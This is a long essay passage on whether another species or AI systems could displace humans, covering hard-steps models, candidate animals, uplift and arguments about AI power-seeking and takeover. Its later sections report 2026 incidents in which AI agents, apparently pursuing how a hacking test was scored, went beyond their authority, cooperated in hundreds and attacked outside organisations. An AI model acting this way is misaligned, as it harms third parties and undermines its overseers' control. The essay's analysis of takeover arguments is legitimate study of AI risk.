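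Animals have less time than this. The longest estimate assumes land plants that tolerate 65 °C, which is far too hot for any large mammal. Oxygen may also run short. Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard estimated in 2021 that it would fall below 1 per cent of its present level in about 1.1 billion years. Open fires would become impossible much earlier. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite estimates that open fires need about 88 per cent of today's oxygen and that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent.

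One billion years is therefore a convenient round figure for what follows, though it may be too high. Even Ward's figure of 500 million years is more than seven times as long as the period since the large dinosaurs died out. Of the three conditions, having enough time is the best supported.

### Convergence and the isolated continents

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks that evolution would probably produce intelligence again. He has collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Flight evolved independently in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and sabre-toothed hunters evolved among both marsupials and placental mammals. Conway Morris's explanation is that physics and the demands of survival allow only a small number of designs to work. According to Big Think, he counts self-aware intelligence among those designs, and points to crows that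 use tools, dolphins that solve problems and octopuses that escape from their enclosures.

The cosmologist Charles Lineweaver disagrees, and in *Paleontological Tests* (2007) he calls the opposing view the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the 1968 film in which apes move into an "intelligence niche" that humans have left empty. Its supporters often cite the palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison, whose measurements of living and fossil skulls show brains growing relative to bodies over 200 million years. Lineweaver replies that anyone who traces a living species' most extreme feature backwards will find a similar trend. Tracing the elephant's trunk, for example, would show a trend towards longer noses. In Jerison's data, most lineages kept roughly the same relative brain size after they separated from the human lineage.

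Dolphins, birds, and the group containing hoofed animals and carnivores are exceptions, since their brains did grow. Lineweaver attributes this to shared ancestry. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans lived about 85 million years ago and already had a head, a small brain and genes that could adjust the brain's size, so both lineages were modifying the same inherited features. This is a good reason not to expect humans on other planets, which was his subject, but a weak argument against a successor on Earth, because any such animal would inherit those features too.

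Lineweaver's evidence from isolated continents is more relevant to whether another species could replace humans. In *Revisiting The Science Behind Planet Of The Apes* (Mullen, 2008), an interview with Leslie Mullen, he describes New Zealand, Madagascar, India, South America and Australia as separate experiments set up by continental drift. He says the difference in relative brain size between humans and the other great apes took two or three million years to develop. These landmasses were isolated for ten to thirty times as long, and South America for about 100 million years. None of them produced a species closer to building a radio telescope than those it started with.

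How much these failures show depends on how often we would expect technological intelligence to evolve. Suppose six landmasses were isolated for 60 million years each, a total of 360 million years of separate evolution. If a landmass produced technological intelligence once in 50 million years on average, the chance that all six would fail is e^(−7.2), or less than one in a thousand. If the average were once in a billion years, that chance would be about 70 per cent. Even at this slower rate, though, six landmasses would have a better than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one such species over another billion years.

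The isolated landmasses Lineweaver cites are strong evidence against a fast and dependable trend towards human-like intelligence, but weak evidence against such intelligence evolving again before the oceans boil. Their starting points were also poor, since New Zealand had almost no land mammals and none of the five landmasses began with an ape. Researchers later confirmed how long the landmasses had been apart, but they still had to measure how far the animals had moved towards the supposed niche, according to The Conversation's *What biological clocks and geological rocks tell us about life in space* (2017).

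### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter approached the question by comparing timescales. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's stable life of 10 billion years, and Carter saw no reason for evolution and nuclear fusion to run on similar timescales. If evolution usually produced intelligent observers in much less time than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared when the Earth was far younger. If it usually took about as long as the Sun's lifetime, that would be a strange coincidence. Carter concluded that evolution usually needs much longer than any star allows. If so, almost every inhabited planet fails to produce observers, and the few that produce them must do so before their star makes them uninhabitable.

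He explained the long average by hard steps, meaning evolutionary changes so improbable that each has an expected wait longer than the planet stays habitable. If there are n of them in sequence, each with an average wait of m years, the chance of completing them all within t years is approximately

P ≈ (t ÷ m)^n ÷ n!

as long as t is much smaller than m. The factorial appears because the steps must happen in the right order. With t at 1 billion years and m at 10 billion, one step has a chance of about 10 per cent, two steps 0.5 per cent, and five steps about one in 12 million.

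In the model, planets where all n hard steps succeed tend to have evenly spaced steps, and the habitable time left after the last one is roughly the total divided by n + 1 (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, 2021). When scientists thought that the Earth had 4 billion years left, this suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut the remainder to about 1 billion, and Carter raised his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The newest climate estimates give a longer remainder, which lowers the count. Oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago, so if 1.85 billion years remain, the formula gives between two and three hard steps.

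A successor species would not have to repeat them all. The origin of life, the complex cell and the many-celled animal are on most lists of hard steps, and all three would still be in place if only humans disappeared. What matters is whether the last step, from an intelligent animal to a technological one, is also hard. For a single step the exact formula is

P = 1 − e^(−t ÷ m)

If a billion years are available and the average wait is 10 million years, the chance of failure is e^(−100), so success is virtually certain. The chance of success falls to 63 per cent if the average wait is 1 billion years, and to about 10 per cent if it is 10 billion. Nobody has measured the average wait, so both sides of the argument about animals could accept every figure for the Earth's future and still differ this widely.

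Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate from the fossil record how long intelligent life typically takes to evolve. They treated the average wait before each of four transitions (life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) as unknown even to an order of magnitude. They then revised their estimates using the dates of these transitions on Earth, correcting for the fact that nobody could be alive to study a planet where the sequence had failed. They concluded that the average waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

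With this correction, once the average wait is much longer than the Earth's lifetime, the fossil dates fit a trillion years as well as a trillion trillion. The result therefore depends heavily on the longest average wait the researcher was willing to consider beforehand. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the dates rule out averages below 1 billion years and fit all longer ones equally well, and that each tenfold range above 1 billion starts out equally likely. If the range considered stops at a trillion years, the average has a one-third probability of being between 1 and 10 billion years, short enough for a successor to have a fair chance. If it stops at 10^20 years, that probability falls to an eleventh. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that any choice of upper limit will be controversial.

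Their last transition also includes more evolutionary change than a successor species would need. It runs from sexual reproduction, at least 1.2 billion years ago, to human language, so it includes the origin of animals, backbones and mammals. Even if the whole transition was a hard step, the difficult part may have come early, in which case crows and rats are already past it.

Mills and colleagues question whether there are any hard steps. Scientists usually call a change improbable because it happened only once, but Mills and colleagues suggest other reasons it might look unique. Evidence of other cases may have vanished. For example, a small amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic organs from bacteria some 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago,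 nobody would have recognised them. Alternatively, the first lineage to make a change may have left no room for others, or altered the planet so that no other lineage could repeat it, which Mills and colleagues call "pulling up the ladder".

Mills and colleagues argue that humans evolved late because the oxygen levels they needed came late. The air has reliably held enough oxygen for people for only about 400 million years, the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. If they are right, Carter's reason for rejecting a short average wait no longer holds. They present their explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not as a disproof of it.

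Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, answers that hard steps could still fall within a shorter window, since a technological civilisation can be unlikely even once the air is breathable. He is right that the oxygen record cannot settle the matter. But if Mills and colleagues are correct, a successor's prospects improve considerably, because the air is already suitable and should stay so for a long time.

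### The estimate from the chimpanzee split

A calculation on an online forum reached a far more confident answer. It took the 5.5 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated as the average time needed to get from a chimpanzee-like animal to a human-like one. The chance that no such species would appear in the next billion years is then

e^(−1,000,000,000 ÷ 5,500,000) ≈ e^(−182) ≈ 10^−79

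Its author allowed that the true chance of failure must be higher, because the model might be wrong.

The arithmetic is correct, but the rate is based on one success, and anyone who calculates it must live on a planet where that success happened, whether the average wait is 5 million years or 5 trillion. The starting point is also chosen in hindsight. The split is when the nearest surviving relative branched off, which every species has, and nothing shows that the step to technology first became possible then.

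Chimpanzees are a fairer test of the forum's rate, because nobody's existence depended on whether they developed technology. They descend from the same ancestor as humans and have had the same 5.5 million years to evolve, but have not developed technology beyond simple tools. If the forum's rate were right, a lineage would have a 37 per cent chance of getting no further in that time. One such case cannot refute the rate, but it would be more likely if the rate were much slower.

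The speed of human evolution may not be evidence that the steps involved were likely. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) add to Carter's model the possibility that a lineage reaches a dead end, settling into another way of life from which it can no longer take the next step. If dead ends are common, the lineages that succeed are those that take the step quickly, before reaching one. If dead ends occur at a rate of a hundred per planetary lifetime, successful lineages take the step in about a hundredth of that lifetime on average, even though the step's true average wait can be many times the age of the Earth. Catastrophes that undo earlier progress have a similar effect.

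Human ancestors may have had only a limited time in which to evolve human intelligence. A population of upright apes that became better at climbing, or lived entirely on roots, might have lost its chance within a few million years. We can observe how long the step took only because our ancestors made it in time, so the short interval between upright apes and humans doesn't show whether the step was easy or extremely hard.

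### The place is already occupied

Biologists call the advantage of a species that got there first "incumbency". Mammals lived alongside the dinosaurs for well over 100 million years and mostly stayed small. Whales and elephants evolved only after the large dinosaurs had gone. An incumbent can keep its place without being better at everything, as long as it holds the food and space a newcomer would need during the long period when the newcomer is still adapting to a new way of life.

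Humans have an unusually strong form of this advantage. A species developing technology would need land, a diet rich enough to feed an energy-hungry brain, and freedom from being hunted, and people already control or use most of the places that offer these. Gizmodo adds that humans tend to keep their preferred surroundings stable, which prevents the kind of upheaval that might favour a cleverer animal. People could also deliberately suppress a rival. The islanders in *Odd John* survived only until the great powers noticed them. An animal species would need at least hundreds of thousands of years to get as far, and during that time it would be dangerous enough to alarm people while still too weak to resist them.

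Incumbency also complicates the evidence about evolution, because if the first technological species suppresses all others, the existence of only one is weak evidence about how likely such species are to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among the relatives of modern humans, and that modern humans then drove the others to extinction. Neanderthals are the obvious example, but they were so closely related to us that they hardly count as an independent case.

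Lineweaver points out that animals in South America and New Zealand evolved for tens of millions of years before people arrived, yet none of them built radio telescopes. The presence of humans can explain why no second technological species exists today, but not why none appeared earlier.

As long as humans remain, the chance of another animal evolving to take their place is close to zero, however favourable its biology. An existing species could realistically do so only after humans were gone. There may be small exceptions in cities, which favour adaptable animals. Raccoons or crows could become somewhat cleverer by living off people, but they would still depend on humans.

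### What the candidates lack

If humans disappeared, some surviving animals would be much better placed than others to develop technology. Besides intelligence, technology requires a body that can make things, a life long and sociable enough for the young to learn from the old, and probably fire.

| Candidate | Main advantages | Main things it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Hands, toolmaking, cooperative hunting | Speech, large numbers, fast reproduction |
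| Crows and their relatives | Toolmaking, problem-solving, wide distribution | Hands, and a body that can carry a much heavier brain |
| Octopuses | Flexible arms, problem-solving | Long lives, parents who teach, access to fire |
| Social insects | Division of labour, vast numbers, farming in some species | Individual brains large enough for open-ended learning |
| Dogs | Social life, skill at reading other animals' attention | Hands, and independence from people |

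Chimpanzees already have more of the necessary traits than any other animal. A 2007 study found them sharpening sticks to use as spears, and they hunt in groups with some regard to rank. But they have few offspring, live in a few shrinking forests and share many diseases with humans. Despite their resemblance to humans, they would not necessarily evolve in the same way. They have spent millions of years adapting to their own way of life, and some of those adaptations may now hinder such a change.

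Flight is the difficulty for crows because it limits their size. A species that lost flight could grow larger, as many island birds have, but its forelimbs would still be wings, so it would still have to make everything with its beak and feet. Crows do at least have a long childhood in which to learn from their parents.

Octopuses show that clever animals can evolve by a very different route from ours, since their lineage separated from the human one about 600 million years ago. They mostly live for only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so each generation has to learn on its own. Longer lives and family groups could evolve, but an octopus would still live under water, where it cannot light a fire or smelt metal. Dolphins also live in water, and they have no arms. Lineweaver points out that they have had large brains for some 20 million years without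 building anything, although some bottlenose dolphins teach their young to fish with sponges.

Ant colonies have the social organisation that a civilisation needs, but individual ants lack the intelligence. Gizmodo attributes this limit to the ant's external skeleton, which cannot grow to the size that a large brain would need. A colony might in principle do the thinking that its members cannot, since it already solves problems that no single ant understands. But it relies on responses that change over evolutionary time, and an ant that met a new problem could not teach the colony a solution within days.

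Dogs are an unusual case because people have bred them for several of the relevant traits. They follow a person's gaze and learn the meanings of words better than most wild animals do. Without people, they would lose much of this ability. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* reports that dogs left to themselves are expected to become more like their wild ancestors.

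Rats have few of these advantages now, but they would probably survive almost anything. Richard Dawkins imagined them outlasting a nuclear war and evolving within 5 million years into herds of grazing rats and sabre-toothed rats that hunt them. He left open whether they would ever produce historians. The descendants of small mammals took about 66 million years to do so the one time it happened, and the descendants of rats would probably need at least as long.

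### Raising another species on purpose

Humans could deliberately raise another species' intelligence where evolution has not. Novelists call this "uplift", a word the American writer David Brin popularised in the 1980s, and the dog in Stapledon's *Sirius* is an earlier example. Uplift could get round the obstacle of human incumbency because humans would be protecting the animals, feeding them and choosing which ones breed.

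Selective breeding alone would be slow in the best candidates. A chimpanzee generation lasts about 25 years, so a hundred generations would take 2,500 years, longer than any breeding programme or government has lasted. Dogs could reach a hundred generations in two or three centuries, but they would need to change more than chimpanzees to take humanity's place.

Genetic engineering might be faster, and a few early experiments have put human genes into monkeys. In 2019 researchers in Kunming, China, described eleven macaques carrying a human version of a gene involved in brain growth. The survivors' brains matured more slowly, as human brains do, and they did better than ordinary macaques on a test of short-term memory, but their brains were no larger. A German and Japanese team reported in 2020 that another gene, found only in humans, produced a larger and more folded cortex in marmoset fetuses.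 The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how such an animal would behave. Language and cumulative learning probably depend on many genes acting together, and on an upbringing that no laboratory has tried to provide.

Even if these obstacles were overcome, an uplifted species would begin with a few thousand individuals at most, living on human property and using human tools. It could take humanity's central place only if people consented, which would make this a handover, or if humanity collapsed at the right moment. People able to redesign a chimpanzee's brain could also redesign their own or build machines, and would have stronger reasons to do both. Uplift seems much more likely to add a capable minority to a world run by humans than to replace them.

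Breeding speaking apes might have a larger effect if humans later died out from an unrelated cause and left a community of these apes behind. The wait for a successor could then fall from millions of years to a few centuries, but only if the apes could live without human support. Breeders who wanted manageable animals would have little reason to encourage that ability.

### Whether a replacement would make up for the loss

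Some people take comfort in the possibility of a successor, because life on Earth might then have a future even if humanity did not. In 2007 the American futures researcher Bruce Tonn compared humanity's prospects with those of a species that might replace it. The numbers used below to explain his comparison are only illustrative.

Suppose the aim is for life from Earth to outlast the planet by spreading elsewhere before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, and that humans have a 30 per cent chance of achieving this while a more careful successor species would have a 50 per cent chance. If a successor is 95 per cent likely to evolve once humans are gone, the overall chance without humans is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5 per cent, which is better than the human figure. If a successor is only 10 per cent likely to evolve, the overall chance is 5 per cent, and losing humanity would be a disaster even by a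 standard that gives humans no special value. The chances with and without humans are equal when a successor is 60 per cent likely to evolve.

Even in the first version, humans have no reason to step aside. If they try, fail and die out without harming the other candidates, a successor can still try later. The chance of at least one success is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.475, or about 63 per cent, which is higher than for either species alone. Stepping aside early would help only if a failing humanity were likely to ruin the Earth for other species or leave them too little time.

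Writers disagree about how likely another intelligent species is to evolve after humans. Big Think's article calls the return of intelligence within 500 million years "the overwhelmingly safe bet", although the philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed for the article, called it "a much smaller chance than people imagine". In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill accepts that a technologically capable species might evolve again but argues that nobody can count on it, because some of the steps that led to humans may have been extremely unlikely.

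The hard-steps argument supports him. Someone who gives equal weight to average waits of 10 million and 10 billion years should put the chance of a successor at about 55 per cent, below the 60 per cent needed in the example. Adding an average wait of a trillion years, with the same weight, lowers the chance to about 37 per cent. These weights are guesses, but no reasonable choice of them puts the chance of no successor anywhere near 10^−79.

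*Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* raises the possibility that a successor species would take most of the planet's resources and farm other animals, much as humans have. The calculation above treats any species that leaves the Earth as equally good, which many people would dispute if the species were cruel.

Robert Harling pointed out in 2020 that the chance of a successor also depends on how humans disappear, because different catastrophes would leave different species alive. In his examples, apes would survive an engineered disease that affects only people, but an asteroid 15 kilometres across would kill every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms, so a successor would have to evolve from something like a rat.

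Harling illustrated the difference with invented figures, in which the disease has a 1 per cent chance of happening in the next century and the asteroid 0.01 per cent. On those odds alone, the disease looks 100 times as serious. If intelligent life fails to return in 70 per cent of cases after the disease and 95 per cent after the asteroid, the chances of permanent loss are 0.7 per cent and 0.0095 per cent, which makes the disease about 74 times as serious. It is still much the greater danger, so in this example the survival of other species changes the priorities only modestly.

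Whether apes outlived humans would matter more if apes and rats differed more in their chances of failing to follow the human path. If apes were almost certain to follow it and rats almost certain not to, a disease that killed every human but spared the apes would be a far smaller loss for the future of intelligence than its death toll suggests. But a disease that could kill every human might well not spare the apes, since it would be likely to infect our closest relatives too.

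Harling made an exception for artificial intelligence. A system that could eliminate humans and went on running the planet would presumably also stop any other intelligent species from evolving. The apes would then again face a dominant competitor, and this one might not die out.

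## Whether greater intelligence would give AI systems control

Unlike another animal species, AI systems could take humanity's place without humans disappearing first. Humanity's existing dominance protects it well against apes and crows but much less against AI systems, because people are building these systems, supplying their hardware and electricity, and competing to make them more capable. It is uncertain whether a more capable system would end up controlling the people who built it.

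### The second species argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the worry in *Human Compatible* (2019) by comparing humans with gorillas. In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, he writes that the gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines that are substantially more intelligent. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the prediction to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told his audience to expect machines "to take control".

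The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called this the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Put together, Ngo's and Russell's versions run as follows:

1. Humans control the Earth because they are more intelligent than other species.
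2. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
3. Those systems will act as agents, making and carrying out plans in pursuit of aims of their own.
4. Those aims will not reliably include leaving humans in control.
5. AI systems will therefore take control, and humans will lose it.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith takes the danger seriously, but in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) he calls the short argument that greater intelligence would give AI systems control "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people decide a great deal about how AI systems turn out. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith makes the same point about comparisons with an alien landing, since with AI "we get to build the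 aliens".

Several steps are missing between the premises and the conclusion. A system whose aims don't include keeping humans in control might still have no use for taking control itself. It might try to take control and fail because people and other AI systems would resist. People would also have to deploy the system with enough access to make an attempt possible.

Carlsmith's longer version fills these gaps with six premises. The first two are that, by 2070, people will be able to build capable systems that plan and understand power, and will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. The last three are that some systems will seek power in damaging ways, that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that the result will be a catastrophe. He put the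 chance of all six at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. Small changes in confidence have a large effect on such an estimate. Giving each premise a 61 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, produces an overall estimate of about 5 per cent, while giving each 68 per cent produces about 10.

Humans could lose their central position in the ecosystem without a catastrophe. Ngo was most confident that people would build systems much more intelligent than themselves, and least confident that those systems would be agents with large-scale goals.

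### Intelligence or accumulated culture

Greater individual intelligence does not always bring dominance. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* notes that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. Similarly, Carlsmith notes that a person without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Researchers who study cultural evolution attribute human success to ideas that accumulate over generations. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, people of fairly modest intelligence who keep inventing and selecting ideas in this way can produce things far more sophisticated than any genius could invent alone. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse designs. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by long soaking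 and toasting. Amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over time, so following the traditional method is safer than reasoning from flavour, which might lead even a clever cook to stop too early.

Culture in turn depends on cooperation. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace cumulative culture to the way hunter-gatherers share camps with unrelated people and often move between camps. They argue that teaching and accurate copying evolved as adaptations to this kind of society. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* likewise attributes how humans have reshaped environments largely to accumulated cultural adaptations. The rise in humanity's share of plant growth during the twentieth century fits this explanation, because it was far too quick for human brains to have changed.

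Intelligence still matters. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from each other, but they accumulate very little knowledge. A more accurate premise would be that humans dominate because they are intelligent enough to build on one another's work and cooperate in very large numbers.

If accumulated culture explains human dominance, a lone superintelligent machine looks less threatening, since it would face everything that billions of people know and own. But developers train AI systems on the books, papers and computer code in which people have stored their culture. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) adds that once one model has learned a skill, anyone with the hardware can copy the model, whereas every human has to learn the skill afresh. On the same premise, access to human culture and the ease of copying make AI systems a greater threat than a high score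 on any test of individual reasoning would.

AI systems still lack much of what human groups have. People own and repair the chips and power stations that AI systems run on, and hold the legal rights to whatever the systems produce.

### How capable AI systems are in 2026

Russell thinks machines will not overtake humans at a single moment, because their abilities are so uneven. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. In 2022 he also described language models' understanding as brittle and often "parrot-like". Systems have since improved greatly, particularly at long tasks.

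METR, an organisation that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates the length of task that a model succeeds on in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Later analyses, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, suggest that the length doubles about every four months.

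At that rate, models would go from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in seven doublings, or a little over two years. Nobody can be confident that the trend will continue, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. In March, it also found an error that had raised recent values by up to 20 per cent.

Completing a task half the time is a low standard for a system that would have to run the world. If a plan needed ten such tasks to succeed in a row, and the system couldn't notice and repair its failures, the plan would work about once in a thousand attempts. METR's tasks also have clear tests of success, unlike running a country or an energy system. The results are good evidence that AI systems are becoming able to work for long periods without help, but much weaker evidence that they could manage without people altogether.

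### Whether capable systems would seek control

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's head of AI, wrote on Twitter that humans would remain the "apex species" even after machines became more intelligent, because the apex species is the one that sets the overall agenda. He argued that the smartest people are not the ones who dominate. He attributed the wish to dominate to evolution in social species with hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, and said that orangutans, which he described as clever but not social, lack it. Engineers could therefore, in his view, build machines that behave like a politician's staff, who may be cleverer than the politician but leave the decisions to their employer.

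LeCun's definition of the apex species works well for the centre of the ecosystem, where setting the direction of change matters more than weight or energy use. He is also right that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to rule. But his examples show only that a machine could lack this wish, not whether engineers know how to build such a machine. His staff analogy also has a weakness, since an employer who understood none of the work and approved whatever the staff proposed would no longer be setting the agenda, however loyal the staff were.

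A machine might also seek control without any drive to dominate, because control is useful for almost any goal. In Russell's example, even a robot that fetches coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because the same means would be useful to agents with very different final goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea mathematically. He considers an agent whose goals are unknown, so that any outcome is as likely to be its favourite as any other. Suppose one door leads to a single fixed outcome and a second leads to a free choice among nine others. The agent's favourite lies behind the second door in nine cases out of ten, so it will probably open that one. Tarsney treats power as this freedom to bring about many outcomes.

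Some options cannot be ranked in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent may do one of two things:

- rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely at 11 per cent each
- raise one outcome of its choice to 25 per cent, leaving the other nine at 8.3 per cent each

An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes the rest equally will rule that outcome out, while an agent that wants only one outcome will raise its chance to 25 per cent. Nobody can predict which option an agent would prefer, or say which gives it more power, without knowing something about its goals.

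Tarsney concludes that the claim about power is partly true but may have little predictive value in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for complete control. It is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost anything it wanted. The argument therefore applies best to systems far more capable than everyone around them, and much less to the systems of 2026.

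How an agent expects to fare without seizing control also matters. Let control be worth 1 to the agent, a failed attempt 0, and its present situation v. If an attempt has a chance p of succeeding, it is worthwhile only when

p > v

An agent already getting most of what it wants (v = 0.9) would need a better than 90 per cent chance of success, while one getting very little (v = 0.1) would take far greater risks.

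Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In the calculation above, such scruples are a cost c that reduces the value of success:

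p × (1 − c) > v

If c is 0.6 and v is 0.5, the agent will not make the attempt even when it is certain to succeed. Thorstad therefore argues that even if power is useful, it does not follow that agents will pursue it, let alone pursue it until humanity is permanently powerless.

Tarsney answers that if an agent's values are unknown, the agent is as likely to want power for its own sake as to be averse to it. Tarsney and Thorstad can agree on the mathematics and still disagree about AI, because Thorstad expects training to give systems something like ordinary scruples. Tarsney says it is unclear whether shaping an AI system's goals will be hard.

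One agent can also have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza whose members are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the order. This stops being true once two of them want different toppings and neither will give way, so the fourth premise, about what AI systems aim for, is crucial.

### Whether their aims would leave humans in charge

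Russell worries that developers give machines fixed objectives, which people are bad at stating completely. A machine could therefore cause harm without developing ambitions of its own. In *Human Compatible* he imagines a system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which induces tumours in every living person so that it can run more trials.

Thorstad replies that a system needs such crude instructions only if it has no understanding of morality, while language models have learned a good deal about it. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours, it refused and gave sensible reasons. He also thinks the best-known laboratory failures come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to open chests with keys but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. His exchange with GPT-4o is reassuring about what the model understands, but it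 is weaker evidence of what a system would do when it had a job to finish and the means to act.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4, or 2, on average. If the machine lets the user stop it, and the user can tell which case it is, the user will prevent the harmful action and the average rises to 6. The machine therefore has a reason to let the user switch it off.

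The machine has less reason to defer as it learns what the user wants. Once it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting for permission. In this example, it also does better by acting at once if it expects the user to judge wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time. This kind of deference is therefore safest while machines know less about human wishes than humans do.

Developers' disclosures in 2026 provide some direct evidence about whether AI systems obey. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) found that the company's own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability had taken part in the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during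 misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These cases count against LeCun's expectation that engineers will simply design obedient AI systems. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to make their systems obey, and neither had managed it reliably. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face case seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They went far beyond their authority to pursue this narrow aim, but did not appear to be seeking control. Hundreds of them also worked together, which is worrying if cooperation is a large part of why humans became dominant.

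These cases are much weaker evidence that displacement has begun. People discovered what the agents had done and contained them, and OpenAI withheld a product as a result, so humans could still change what the systems did. Two of the three cases arose in tests of hacking ability, which are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary work. The disclosures also don't give a failure rate, because nobody can count unnoticed incidents. But OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Regaining control afterwards would be of little use if a system could do irreversible harm in a few days.

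Thorstad wrote in June 2026, before these three disclosures, that no known example of misdirected goals came close to supporting the catastrophic version of the argument. The July agents were far more capable than the one that hoarded keys, but their actions still fell well short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

### The bee comparison

Greater capability makes it easier for one species to destroy another, but also to avoid it or work with it. Humans might survive under more powerful AI systems by being useful, as bees have survived under humans. People now protect bees because bees pollinate crops and nobody has a cheap replacement, although twelve thousand years ago, bees that could think about the future would have had good reason to fear people. Powerful species can also avoid weaker ones, as swimmers avoid jellyfish, or ignore them, as people ignore most plankton.

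This argument is a good reply to the claim that a more intelligent species must exterminate a weaker one. Humans would also have an advantage over most animals, because they can already communicate with AI systems and so have many more ways to cooperate with them. People might pay ants to inspect narrow pipes, for example, but they cannot explain the job to an ant or agree a price.

In this comparison, however, humans are no longer at the centre. Beekeepers decide where the hives stand and which queens breed, and farmers decide what to plant and which pesticides to use. Bees affect these decisions only by being useful, and cannot change them. Humans in the same position would avoid exclusion, but they would be demoted even if machines looked after them well.

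Usefulness can also end. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work. AI Frontiers makes the same point about people, who might be useful to AGI "at first". A more capable system could find new uses for human workers, but it could also build better substitutes for them.

The many peaceful relationships in nature offer limited reassurance about AI, because most species do not compete for the same things. People are not hostile to most forest animals, but they have destroyed those animals' habitat by clearing forests for farmland. AI systems that were indifferent to humans could harm them in the same way if the systems needed a lot of land and energy and the easiest way to get them was to take what people were using.

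People can still decide what kinds of AI system to build and how much access to give them, whereas bees had no influence over how humans evolved. AI Frontiers argues that humans could in principle build AGI and remain dominant, but only through a deliberate international effort quite unlike the present race between companies.

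## Whether natural selection could favour AI systems over humans

Natural selection could favour AI systems even if they had no aims, whereas the argument from intelligence depends on what they aim for. A trait spreads if the things that have it leave more copies than those that lack it, as antibiotic resistance does among bacteria. If AI systems that take resources and escape control leave more copies than obedient ones, they could become common even though no engineer wanted them.

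### What selection needs

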